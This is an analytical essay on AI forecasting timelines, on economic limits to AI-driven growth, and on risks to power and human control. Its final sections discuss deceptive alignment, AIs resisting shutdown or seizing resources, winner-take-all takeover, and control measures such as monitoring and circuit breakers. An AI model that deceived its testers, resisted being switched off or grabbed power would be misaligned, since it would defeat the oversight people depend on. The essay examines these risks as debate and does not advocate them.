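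The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the key step sooner. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (10 November 2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather fire all of its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

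METR's report changed the group's minds more than any other evidence. In August, even its most aggressive forecaster, director Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His version of the group's model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

They checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste along a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic gives late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate, and a later date when the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

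The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic or on reports from the company and its staff. An error in either source would move several of the dates together. When a model gives an event a 4% chance and it happens, there is reason to doubt the model as well as to update the date. The group says this too, and had reached no firm conclusion about what went wrong.

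Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's view had changed because of METR's finding and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. Because computers can check mathematics, these results are weaker evidence of how well AI chooses research projects.

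This date is unusually early even among people who worry about an explosion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most of them expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate urgently needs better and far more concrete evidence.

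### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have been too early before. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

Kokotajlo's forecasting record is better than most. In 2021 he published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, and Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who didn't notice the date could take it for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge, but the story made specific claims that anyone can check.

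In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on *AI 2027*'s measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace they had forecast. The best score on a standard test of fixing software bugs was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with the 85% they had predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted, but AI's contribution to AI research was behind their forecast. In July they revised their 65% estimate to about 75%.

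At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff, the year in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. By this measure the scenario was off by about a year, which is a small error for a forecast of such an extreme event if the event happens, but its partial accuracy on benchmarks will matter little if it doesn't.

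In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview from August, Lifland says that the dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. The group still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. A year can be the most likely one and still fall before the median if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later years. For example, 2027 could have a 15% chance, more than any other single year, while half of the probability lay after 2029.

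Since then the group's dates have moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI automates all coding | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI automates all coding | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The December forecast came from a new model introduced in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. The milestones in the table differ, and a company could automate all of its coding well before it could do without human researchers, so the forecast moved forward by more than the dates suggest.

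Kokotajlo's revision in April shows how sensitive such dates are to the assumptions behind them. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that he had cut his estimate of the time in which AI time horizons double from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% time horizon he thought full automation of coding would require from three years of work to one. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours, its level in April, and doubles at a steady rate, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. The old assumptions then put full automation five and a half years away, and the new ones three and a half. Neither set of assumptions was unreasonable, and nobody can measure the required horizon in advance.

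A critic could fairly say that a forecast date that moves by years within months can't guide a decision that takes years to carry out. But the group changed its dates in response to public evidence, and it had told readers to expect changes in both directions. Forecasters who never changed their dates would have done worse in 2026.

A survey about AI progress in 2025 also gives some reason to take early dates seriously. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that these forecasters slightly overestimated the end-of-2025 score on the bug-fixing test, predicting 88% when the true figure was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. Their errors over a single year don't show whether they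 are right about 2030.

### What could cause long delays

The most obvious cause of delay would be that current methods can't produce good researchers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's and Google's data on real work contradict the curves behind forecasts of an early intelligence explosion. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's time horizons implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, while METR's evidence of acceleration comes only from Anthropic. Naam and METR could therefore both be right about the companies they studied.

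If AI research needs a conceptual breakthrough, as many academics in the interviews believed, nobody can say when it will come. But if the chance of one were 5% a year, the median wait would be about 14 years, and the chance of waiting more than 50 years would be only 8%. Such a delay would badly undermine forecasts of 2027 but hardly affect the 150-year claim.

AI companies could run out of money before they run out of ideas. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year. At that pace, a company that spent $10 billion this year would spend almost $1.9 trillion in the fourth year from now, and in the seventh more than the United States currently produces in a year. Spending must therefore slow within a few years unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. If revenue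 growth is slowing, revenue is less likely to keep paying for the chips.

A slowdown in spending would slow progress considerably but not stop it. The company in the earlier example gains 12-fold a year, threefold from algorithms and fourfold from compute. If its compute stopped growing, the threefold gain would remain, which is about 44% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale, so ten years of progress at the old pace would take about 23. The delay would be longer if researchers also lacked compute for experiments. Local opposition that cancels data centres would slow progress in the same way. Lifland and Kokotajlo's window for takeoff was late 2027 to mid-2029, and it moved to mid-2028 to mid-2030 when they allowed for slower growth in compute and staff.

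Governments and companies could also slow down on purpose. The forecasts for 2027 and Christiano's one-in-three estimate both assume that they won't. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have secured them against theft, which he thinks would take months at least, and possibly 6 to 12 months. He admits that few people share this view.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation instead. His recent essay on the subject, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197*, proposes, among other measures, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. That would set a minimum generation time. If a round would otherwise take a month, the wait would stretch it to three or four months, and a company could complete three or four rounds a year instead of twelve.

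Such measures would postpone an explosion by months or a few years. Only a ban lasting generations would make the 150-year claim false, and in 2011 one of Muehlhauser's readers expected people to insist on something close to that. Another reader, drethelin, replied that any country would gain a lot by cheating and could do so easily, because AI is mostly code rather than hardware that outsiders can track.

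Drethelin was half wrong about that, since training a leading model now takes huge data centres that are hard to hide. But if algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, the compute needed for a given level of AI falls about 59,000-fold in ten years. A ban on large data centres would then have to cover smaller and smaller ones. To last a century, it would also have to stop research on algorithms, which a few people can do on ordinary computers.

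## Would much faster AI progress transform science and the economy as quickly?

The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are about what a few AI companies will build. The effect on everyone else depends on how quickly better AI turns into new medicines, products and ways of working. Critics can therefore accept an early intelligence explosion and still expect the rest of the world to change slowly.

### More minds, but no hands

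David Deutsch objects that the world already has billions of human minds. This is a reason to doubt that a single human-level machine would change much, but a weaker reason to doubt that a large number of them would. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. That is 0.25% of the world's population, but most people don't do research. The human population also grows by less than 1% a year, and a company's AI workforce can grow far faster. Even if each AI system were no better than a person, as Deutsch assumes, research effort could grow far faster than it ever has.

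Deutsch would still be right if progress depended mostly on something other than the number of minds at work. One candidate is physical ability. Muehlhauser quotes Intel co-founder Gordon Moore as saying that human development involves much more than intellect, because people can also manipulate things with their fingers and the rest of their bodies. Moore didn't see how machines would close that gap even if they became more capable intellectually. Muehlhauser replied only that robotics was making strong progress too.

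That reply is only partly right, since Jack Clark doesn't expect two-legged robots to do useful work alongside tradespeople until 2028. A better reply is that people can do the physical work for AI. A chemist can carry out an experiment that an AI system designed, so AI can contribute to chemistry without having hands.

But it does limit the speed. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight of laboratory work and trials. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the drug would still take eight years. AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. If that doubled the share of trials that succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although patients would wait almost as long for each one.

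### From invention to everyday use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think habits and institutions hold technology back as much as physical work does. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades.

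Their main example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners who switched from steam to electricity gained little at first. As Narayanan explained in an interview with O'Reilly, a steam-powered factory ran on one big central engine, while electricity could supply many small, specialised machines. Large gains came only after owners redesigned their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

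AI has already faced similar delays. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to check, and mistakes can be dangerous. For example, the health-software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

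The need to learn from the real world slows product development too. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but their development has taken more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to experiment on people or organisations, from drug testing to economic policy.

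Their essay allows that recursive self-improvement might bring "unbounded speedups in methods", though they expect AI's share of the research to rise gradually. They say their argument about slow impact holds however fast the methods improve. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that an AI system cannot remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. When people who expect an early explosion ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will be much like 2025.

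A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts much of this argument and says it is probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption is due to institutions and tells us little about AI itself, or about the world in 50 years. It also disputes the choice of comparisons, because social media, search engines and smartphones spread in years. Others doubt that diffusion is as slow as it used to be. An article published by the IMF (2025) notes that information technology raised productivity much faster than steam power did, and concludes that societies have become better at using new technologies.

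AI might also avoid some of the delay that held back electricity. An AI system that worked like a remote employee could use a company's existing email, documents and software, so no one would have to rebuild the office. The time saved would depend on how reliable the system is and how much of the job people have never written down. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this unwritten knowledge a large obstacle.

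The history of electricity is good evidence against a sudden transformation but not against a large one, since electricity did transform civilisation. It also has little bearing on AI research. AI companies are among the first users of their own technology, so they can start using an improved model to develop the next one almost immediately. The 40-year delay is therefore little reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but it is a good reason to expect one to affect hospitals, courts and factories much later than it affects AI companies.

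### Why free software would make us only 2% richer

Charles Jones, whose 1995 model of innovation economists now apply to AI, explains the delay by the work that still depends on people, without relying on habits or institutions. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet did not change the trend. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers do vast calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which ones are worth doing.

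Jones calls such tasks weak links. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The shuttle would have exploded even if all its other parts had been perfect. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that economic growth may similarly depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

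Jones uses software as an example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, puts software at about 2% of the US economy. If AI made software free and unlimited, people would use far more of it, but they would still need houses, food, nurses and electricity, which free software would not make unlimited.

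The gain depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else. If a share *s* of the economy becomes unlimited and the amount of everything else stays the same, total output is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *s*)^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so free software multiplies output by 1/0.98, a gain of 2%. Ten times as much software would already give a gain of 1.8%, so going from there to an infinite amount adds almost nothing. An intelligence explosion in software might bring the 2% gain sooner, but it would not make it bigger.

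The table shows what happens when AI makes larger parts of the economy free.

| Share that becomes free and unlimited | Total output if σ is 0.2 | Total output if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% higher | 2% higher |
| 10% | 3% higher | 11% higher |
| 50% | 19% higher | 2 times as high |
| 90% | 1.8 times as high | 10 times as high |
| 99% | 3.2 times as high | 100 times as high |

Most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last few tasks, so Jones does not expect growth to accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

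According to Conversable Economist, one of Jones's illustrative calculations shows output rising by 19% if all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, were automated. The formula gives the same figure when σ, which measures how easily the two halves of the economy can replace each other, is 0.2. When σ is 0.5, output would double. The gain would therefore be as small as 19% only if the two halves can hardly replace each other or the supply of AI labour is limited.

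The formula assumes that the replaced workers do nothing afterward. If they could all move into the other half of the economy and double the inputs there, output would rise about 2.4-fold even with a σ of 0.2. That is an upper limit, because a retrained accountant can't replace land or machinery. Still, much of the gain from automation could come from people moving to the work that remains, and retraining them takes years.

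Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth of the next 73 years, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. In their model, the remaining tasks are weak links that soon limit the gains from better machines, and growth continues because machines take over more of those tasks.

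They then simulate two futures. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve as fast as the computer industry has, simulated income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060.

Jones and Tonetti made their historical estimates by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". Their faster simulation assumes that everything improves as quickly as computers did in recent decades, but AI would improve much faster than that in an intelligence explosion. If AI could use its extra abilities to automate the remaining tasks, income would take off sooner.

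In slides from May 2026, Jones says AI will change the world "much more" between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He summarises his simulations by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly!" Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he mainly disputes the speed of the change.

### Fast progress in mathematics, slow progress elsewhere

Jones's argument concerns tasks that AI hasn't automated, and Cunningham and colleagues ask whether an intelligence explosion would make AI better at them. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. An AI system that became very good at making training more efficient could speed up AI research even if it couldn't run a hotel.

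Narrow progress would carry over into the economy if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raised broad capabilities by as much as the last. But suppose the first doubling added 4 points to some measure of broad capability, the next 2, the next 1, and so on. The total gain would never reach 8 points, however quickly the doublings came. Cunningham and colleagues think something like this could happen if AI lacked the data to learn messier kinds of work.

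They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. This would mostly affect tasks that a computer can check, such as programming, games and mathematics. AI might solve famous mathematical puzzles and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while progress in less self-contained fields is slow.

The record of 2026 fits this description fairly well. AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, while most executives reported no effect of AI on their firms. But the same pattern would appear if AI were improving broadly and firms were slow to adopt it, so we can't tell from it whether limited capabilities or slow adoption is holding the economy back. A trial that gave a few well-prepared firms the newest systems and plenty of help would be more informative. If those firms gained a lot, slow adoption would be the better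 explanation.

A narrow intelligence explosion might broaden. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system trained only to raise its benchmark scores could discover a way for AI to learn on the job from very few examples. That would remove much of the data shortage that kept its progress narrow.

### The case for explosive growth

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years by greatly increasing the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI grows about 25-fold a year. If those rates continue once AI does as much research as people do, total research labour will grow 13-fold in the following year.

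The comparison favors AI because it counts the growth in AI's computing power but not in the computing power that human researchers use. It also leaves open how much of research is thinking. If thinking makes up half of the inputs and σ is 0.5, even unlimited thinking would only double the pace, so a century of progress would still take 50 years. To fit a century into five years at the same σ, thinking would have to make up 95% of the inputs. This may be true of mathematics and some software, but it seems very unlikely for medicine.

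AI would therefore also have to speed up physical work. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 463* that researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA have built ENPIRE, software that has physical robots try something, measure the result and try again, as AI agents do with code. Clark calls it a crude self-improvement loop. It is a small step compared with running a factory, but it weakens Moore's objection because robots could now improve with less human help.

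Automated laboratories would speed up science because they can run all week, which is 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour week, and their owners can build several. But some experiments can't go faster. Cells still need time to grow, and a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. More laboratories would let researchers run more of these studies at once, which helps when the studies don't depend on each other's results.

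In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which AI makes growth explosive, a possibility that Jones and Tonetti also acknowledge. Today, building more machines brings diminishing returns because the number of people who can operate them is limited. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, that limit would disappear.

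If robots and factories could build a complete copy of themselves in two years, and the economy put everything into copying, output could grow by 41% a year without any new inventions. If AI also did the research, the machines would improve, and each copy would take less time than the last. Growth would then speed up and could even become singular, with output heading towards infinity in a finite time.

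Such models only work if AI can automate nearly every task and there is enough land, energy and raw materials for all the copies. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that much depends on how complex tasks can get. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, people never run out of work, wages may rise for ever, and weak links would never go away.

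Supporters of the explosive-growth and weak-links arguments therefore agree that growth could become extremely fast once machines can do everything. They mostly disagree about how long the last few per cent of tasks will take to automate. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also attributes the dispute largely to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks. Economists have published estimates that AI will raise output by 4% by 2040, while some AI researchers and chief executives expect large effects within years.

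Forecasts that start from Jones's model can differ widely too. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's analysis sensible, but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones allows. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by then. Even that would be a massive change by ordinary standards, since an economy doubles in less than six years at 13%, compared with 35 years at 2%.

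The steady 2% growth of the past 150 years is weaker evidence against such forecasts than it looks, because growth has changed speed before. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) quotes the economist Steven Landsburg, who notes that for most of history almost everyone lived on the modern equivalent of $400 to $600 a year. Then, a couple of centuries ago, incomes in the West began to grow at an unprecedented rate of about 0.75% a year. That change took generations, however, and a jump to 30% would be far larger.

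### What the economic data show so far

Most estimates of AI's effect on the economy are still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calculated in November that building data centres had so far added about 0.3% to US GDP, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. The effect is small partly because American companies import much of the equipment. Furman described the signs that AI has raised productivity as "debatable and not large".

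Furman's 0.3% measures spending on AI, not what AI produces. A data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody finds a use for it. The figure therefore can't show whether an intelligence explosion would transform the economy, and neither could the end of a construction boom.

The survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on their firms, is more relevant to this question. Cunningham and colleagues report that on average the executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If both forecasts are right, firms will produce slightly more with about 0.6% less labour. The executives were forecasting ordinary progress, and probably few of them were imagining AI that improves ten times as fast.

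Economists' forecasts for the next decade vary more. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimates 0.7. Over ten years, the first would raise productivity by less than 1% and the second by about 7%. Neither is an estimate of what would follow an intelligence explosion.

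Software development should be one of the first industries to change, and studies of programmers show both gains and bottlenecks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output using AI. Code changes per developer did double, and the company did not have to undo a larger share of them.

But more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. Coding 2.8 times as fast would produce 1.3 times as many releases if writing code made up a little over a third of the work of releasing software. The rest, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to use it, would then be the weak links. This is the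 best direct evidence for Jones's argument, though companies may still be learning to use AI for those other tasks.

GDP also misses some of what AI is worth to people. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers suggest that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn. Conversable Economist makes a similar point about medicine: AI-based research might give people decades of extra healthy life, which few would call a small impact even if measured growth stayed at 2%.

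All of these figures describe AI that companies have already built and sold, and even this evidence comes with a delay. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the early findings weak signals, because earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data. A fast-growing effect can also be hard to see at first. If AI added 0.1% to output this year and the gain doubled every year, it would still be under 1% after three years, which is easy to miss among ordinary ups and downs, but after ten years it would have roughly doubled the size of the economy.

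Small effects today therefore do little to rule out large ones in the 2030s, but they aren't evidence for large ones either. The data are more useful for testing how quickly firms turn new abilities into output. Narayanan and Kapoor's account would look much stronger if the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling for several more years while firms still reported no gains, and much weaker if gains spread from programming to law, design and medicine within a year or two of AI becoming good at each.

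An intelligence explosion could begin without most people noticing. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball argues that automated AI research might greatly speed up AI progress while the public and policymakers see only another series of better models. He expects commentators would then say that the promised automation of AI research had come to nothing. He considers this the pessimistic scenario and thinks much more noticeable effects are also possible.

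## Would it shift power or put human control at risk?

An intelligence explosion could change who holds power well before it changed GDP. A company or an army with far better AI than its rivals could break into their computer networks while hospitals and factories carried on much as before. AI systems could also gain power that nobody meant to give them. Critics doubt each of these outcomes for separate reasons.

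### Would one project leave the rest behind?

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that once a project had an AI able to improve itself, the AI would gain abilities too fast for competitors to respond. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that whether one project could get so far ahead depended on how quickly AI improved. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, two projects would be unlikely to make the jump at the same time. The first to do so could then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. If the jump took many years, several projects could make it at about the same time.

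The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, expected no such leader. In a passage quoted by lukeprog, he compared minds with cities. The parts of a city depend on one another so heavily that nobody knows enough to redesign it all at once, so cities improve gradually, and Hanson thought minds would too. He also argued that theories that improve many abilities at once are very rare. Removing a handicap can have that effect, as when someone recovers from a fever, but most good ideas help with only a narrow range of tasks.

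Muehlhauser replied that an AI could quickly improve itself in thousands of separate ways, because digital minds are fast and easy to copy. This is a good answer to the claim that piecemeal progress must be slow, but it doesn't explain why one project would get far ahead. If progress consists of thousands of small improvements, rivals will find many of them independently, and missing any one won't set them back much.

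Katja Grace, who later led the largest survey of AI researchers, suggested that humans came to dominate other species because species share almost no useful information with each other, while people share a lot. A LessWrong writer called rwallace made a similar point about engineers, who routinely copy each other's inventions. Muehlhauser answered that engineers can't install an AI's algorithm in their own brains, but a rival company can put the algorithm into its own AI. His better reply was that a self-improving AI might not share its secrets.

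These views predict different gaps between the leading companies and the rest. If Yudkowsky is right, the gap should stay modest until one project passes a threshold, then grow suddenly and permanently. Hanson's view implies several leaders, each ahead at different things. On Grace's view, followers should trail by about the time ideas take to spread.

Public evidence as of 2026 fits Hanson and Grace better. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson that put open models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones. When Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the ECI in November, OpenAI roughly matched it within a week. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Hanson's view of general theories has held up less well, since training one kind of network on more text with more compute has improved translation,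 coding and mathematics together. But every large company could use that method, and the gains came over several years, so no company pulled far ahead.

The public record leaves out unreleased models, such as the three that METR saw at Anthropic. A company that kept its best model for its own research could build a lead that outsiders would not notice. Companies may also be sharing less of what they know. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention recent signs of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and Anthropic redacted METR's report partly because the details could help competitors go faster.

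Even if ideas keep spreading as fast as they do now, a rival's delay in catching up matters more when progress speeds up. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year at the normal pace and a rival follows the leader's path after a fixed delay. The table shows how many times as much AI labour the leader gets from each chip as the rival does.

| Pace of progress | Rival four months behind | Rival one month behind |
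|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times normal | 2.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 times normal | 3 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times normal | 39 times | 2.5 times |

A rival could make up for a 1.4-fold lead by buying 40% more chips, but it could hardly buy 39 times as many to make up for a 39-fold lead. Ord likewise argues that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Grace's argument against a single leader would then hold only if ideas also spread much faster than they do today. AI agents might help by studying and reproducing competitors' products, but staff would still change jobs at human speed.

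Grace's comparison also has little bearing on AI systems as a group. Companies can copy each other's algorithms, but Muehlhauser was right that people can't copy them into their own heads. Humans could therefore be in the position of the other species even if no company were ahead.

### Does harm need malice?

Jeff Hawkins wrote that no intelligent machine will "wake up" one day and decide to enslave its creators. The mathematician John Casti thought people and machines would more likely than not coexist peacefully, unless human interests started to interfere with those of the machines.

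Muehlhauser agreed that AI would not be malevolent, but he thought most designs for a runaway superintelligence would kill people unintentionally. The reason is the exception that Casti made. A system with almost any ambitious goal will do better with more money, energy and computing power, and worse if someone switches it off, so its interests could conflict with ours without any ill will. The standard example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which takes over the world's resources, including those that people need to survive.

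This reply defeats Hawkins's objection, because harm doesn't require hatred. Muehlhauser's word "most" is harder to defend, because he gave no count of designs and companies don't pick designs at random. They train AI on human writing, correct behavior they dislike, and withdraw products that embarrass them.

Narayanan and Kapoor develop this criticism further. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones, so a system that misreads instructions this badly should never get control of a factory, let alone the world.

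A system could also behave well during tests and badly once it had enough power. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, where alignment is the effort to make AI pursue what its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but consider it an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

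Building trust gradually takes time, however. Under ordinary progress, a company might use a system for minor work for a year before giving it anything important. In an explosion, that year could bring ten years of progress, and the company would have to trust a new system before it had learned much about the old one. Ord adds that bigger jumps between models would remove society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does.

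In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), the philosopher Archer and co-author Nobel Suhendra argue that the paperclip story contradicts itself. It requires a machine general enough to take over the world yet unable to notice that its order to make paperclips has become absurd. A chess engine can pursue its goal blindly because it only encounters legal chess positions. Archer and Suhendra argue that a truly general intelligence, like a person, would question the command.

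Archer and Suhendra confuse understanding an order with caring about its purpose. A swindler may understand what a customer wants and still cheat them. An AI could likewise know that its developers never meant it to seize a power station, and do it anyway because its training had rewarded something else. Archer and Suhendra also think that today's language models pose risks and can't question their own plans. If so, a company that gave such a model a lot of power would have good reason to fear that it would follow orders too literally.

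Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that research could show the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war over a decade is different, because no measurement today could reveal whether a war will happen.

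The comparison is helpful, but it is as much a reason for urgency as for calm. Astronomers took the 2% risk seriously enough to keep measuring, and they had years to do it. An intelligence explosion would leave much less time to find out whether the risk was zero.

One reader of Muehlhauser's page argued that focusing on an explosion was a mistake. If people changed their own nature through technology, the reader said, human values could lose their influence over the future slowly but just as irrevocably. So even if critics are right that an explosion won't happen, people could still lose control more gradually.

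### Power without superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think that talk of "intelligence" confuses the subject, and they focus instead on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more such tool, so they compare AI with people who use AI, and they don't expect AI systems to be meaningfully more capable than such people.

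Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control in two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and then they use that power against human interests. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they work on alignment to prevent the second step. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but a very capable system can still be denied power, such as access to a bank account.

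Their methods come largely from ordinary engineering. A company can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. It can make important actions reversible and use simpler, more reliable AI to check more complex systems. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose out to a less careful competitor.

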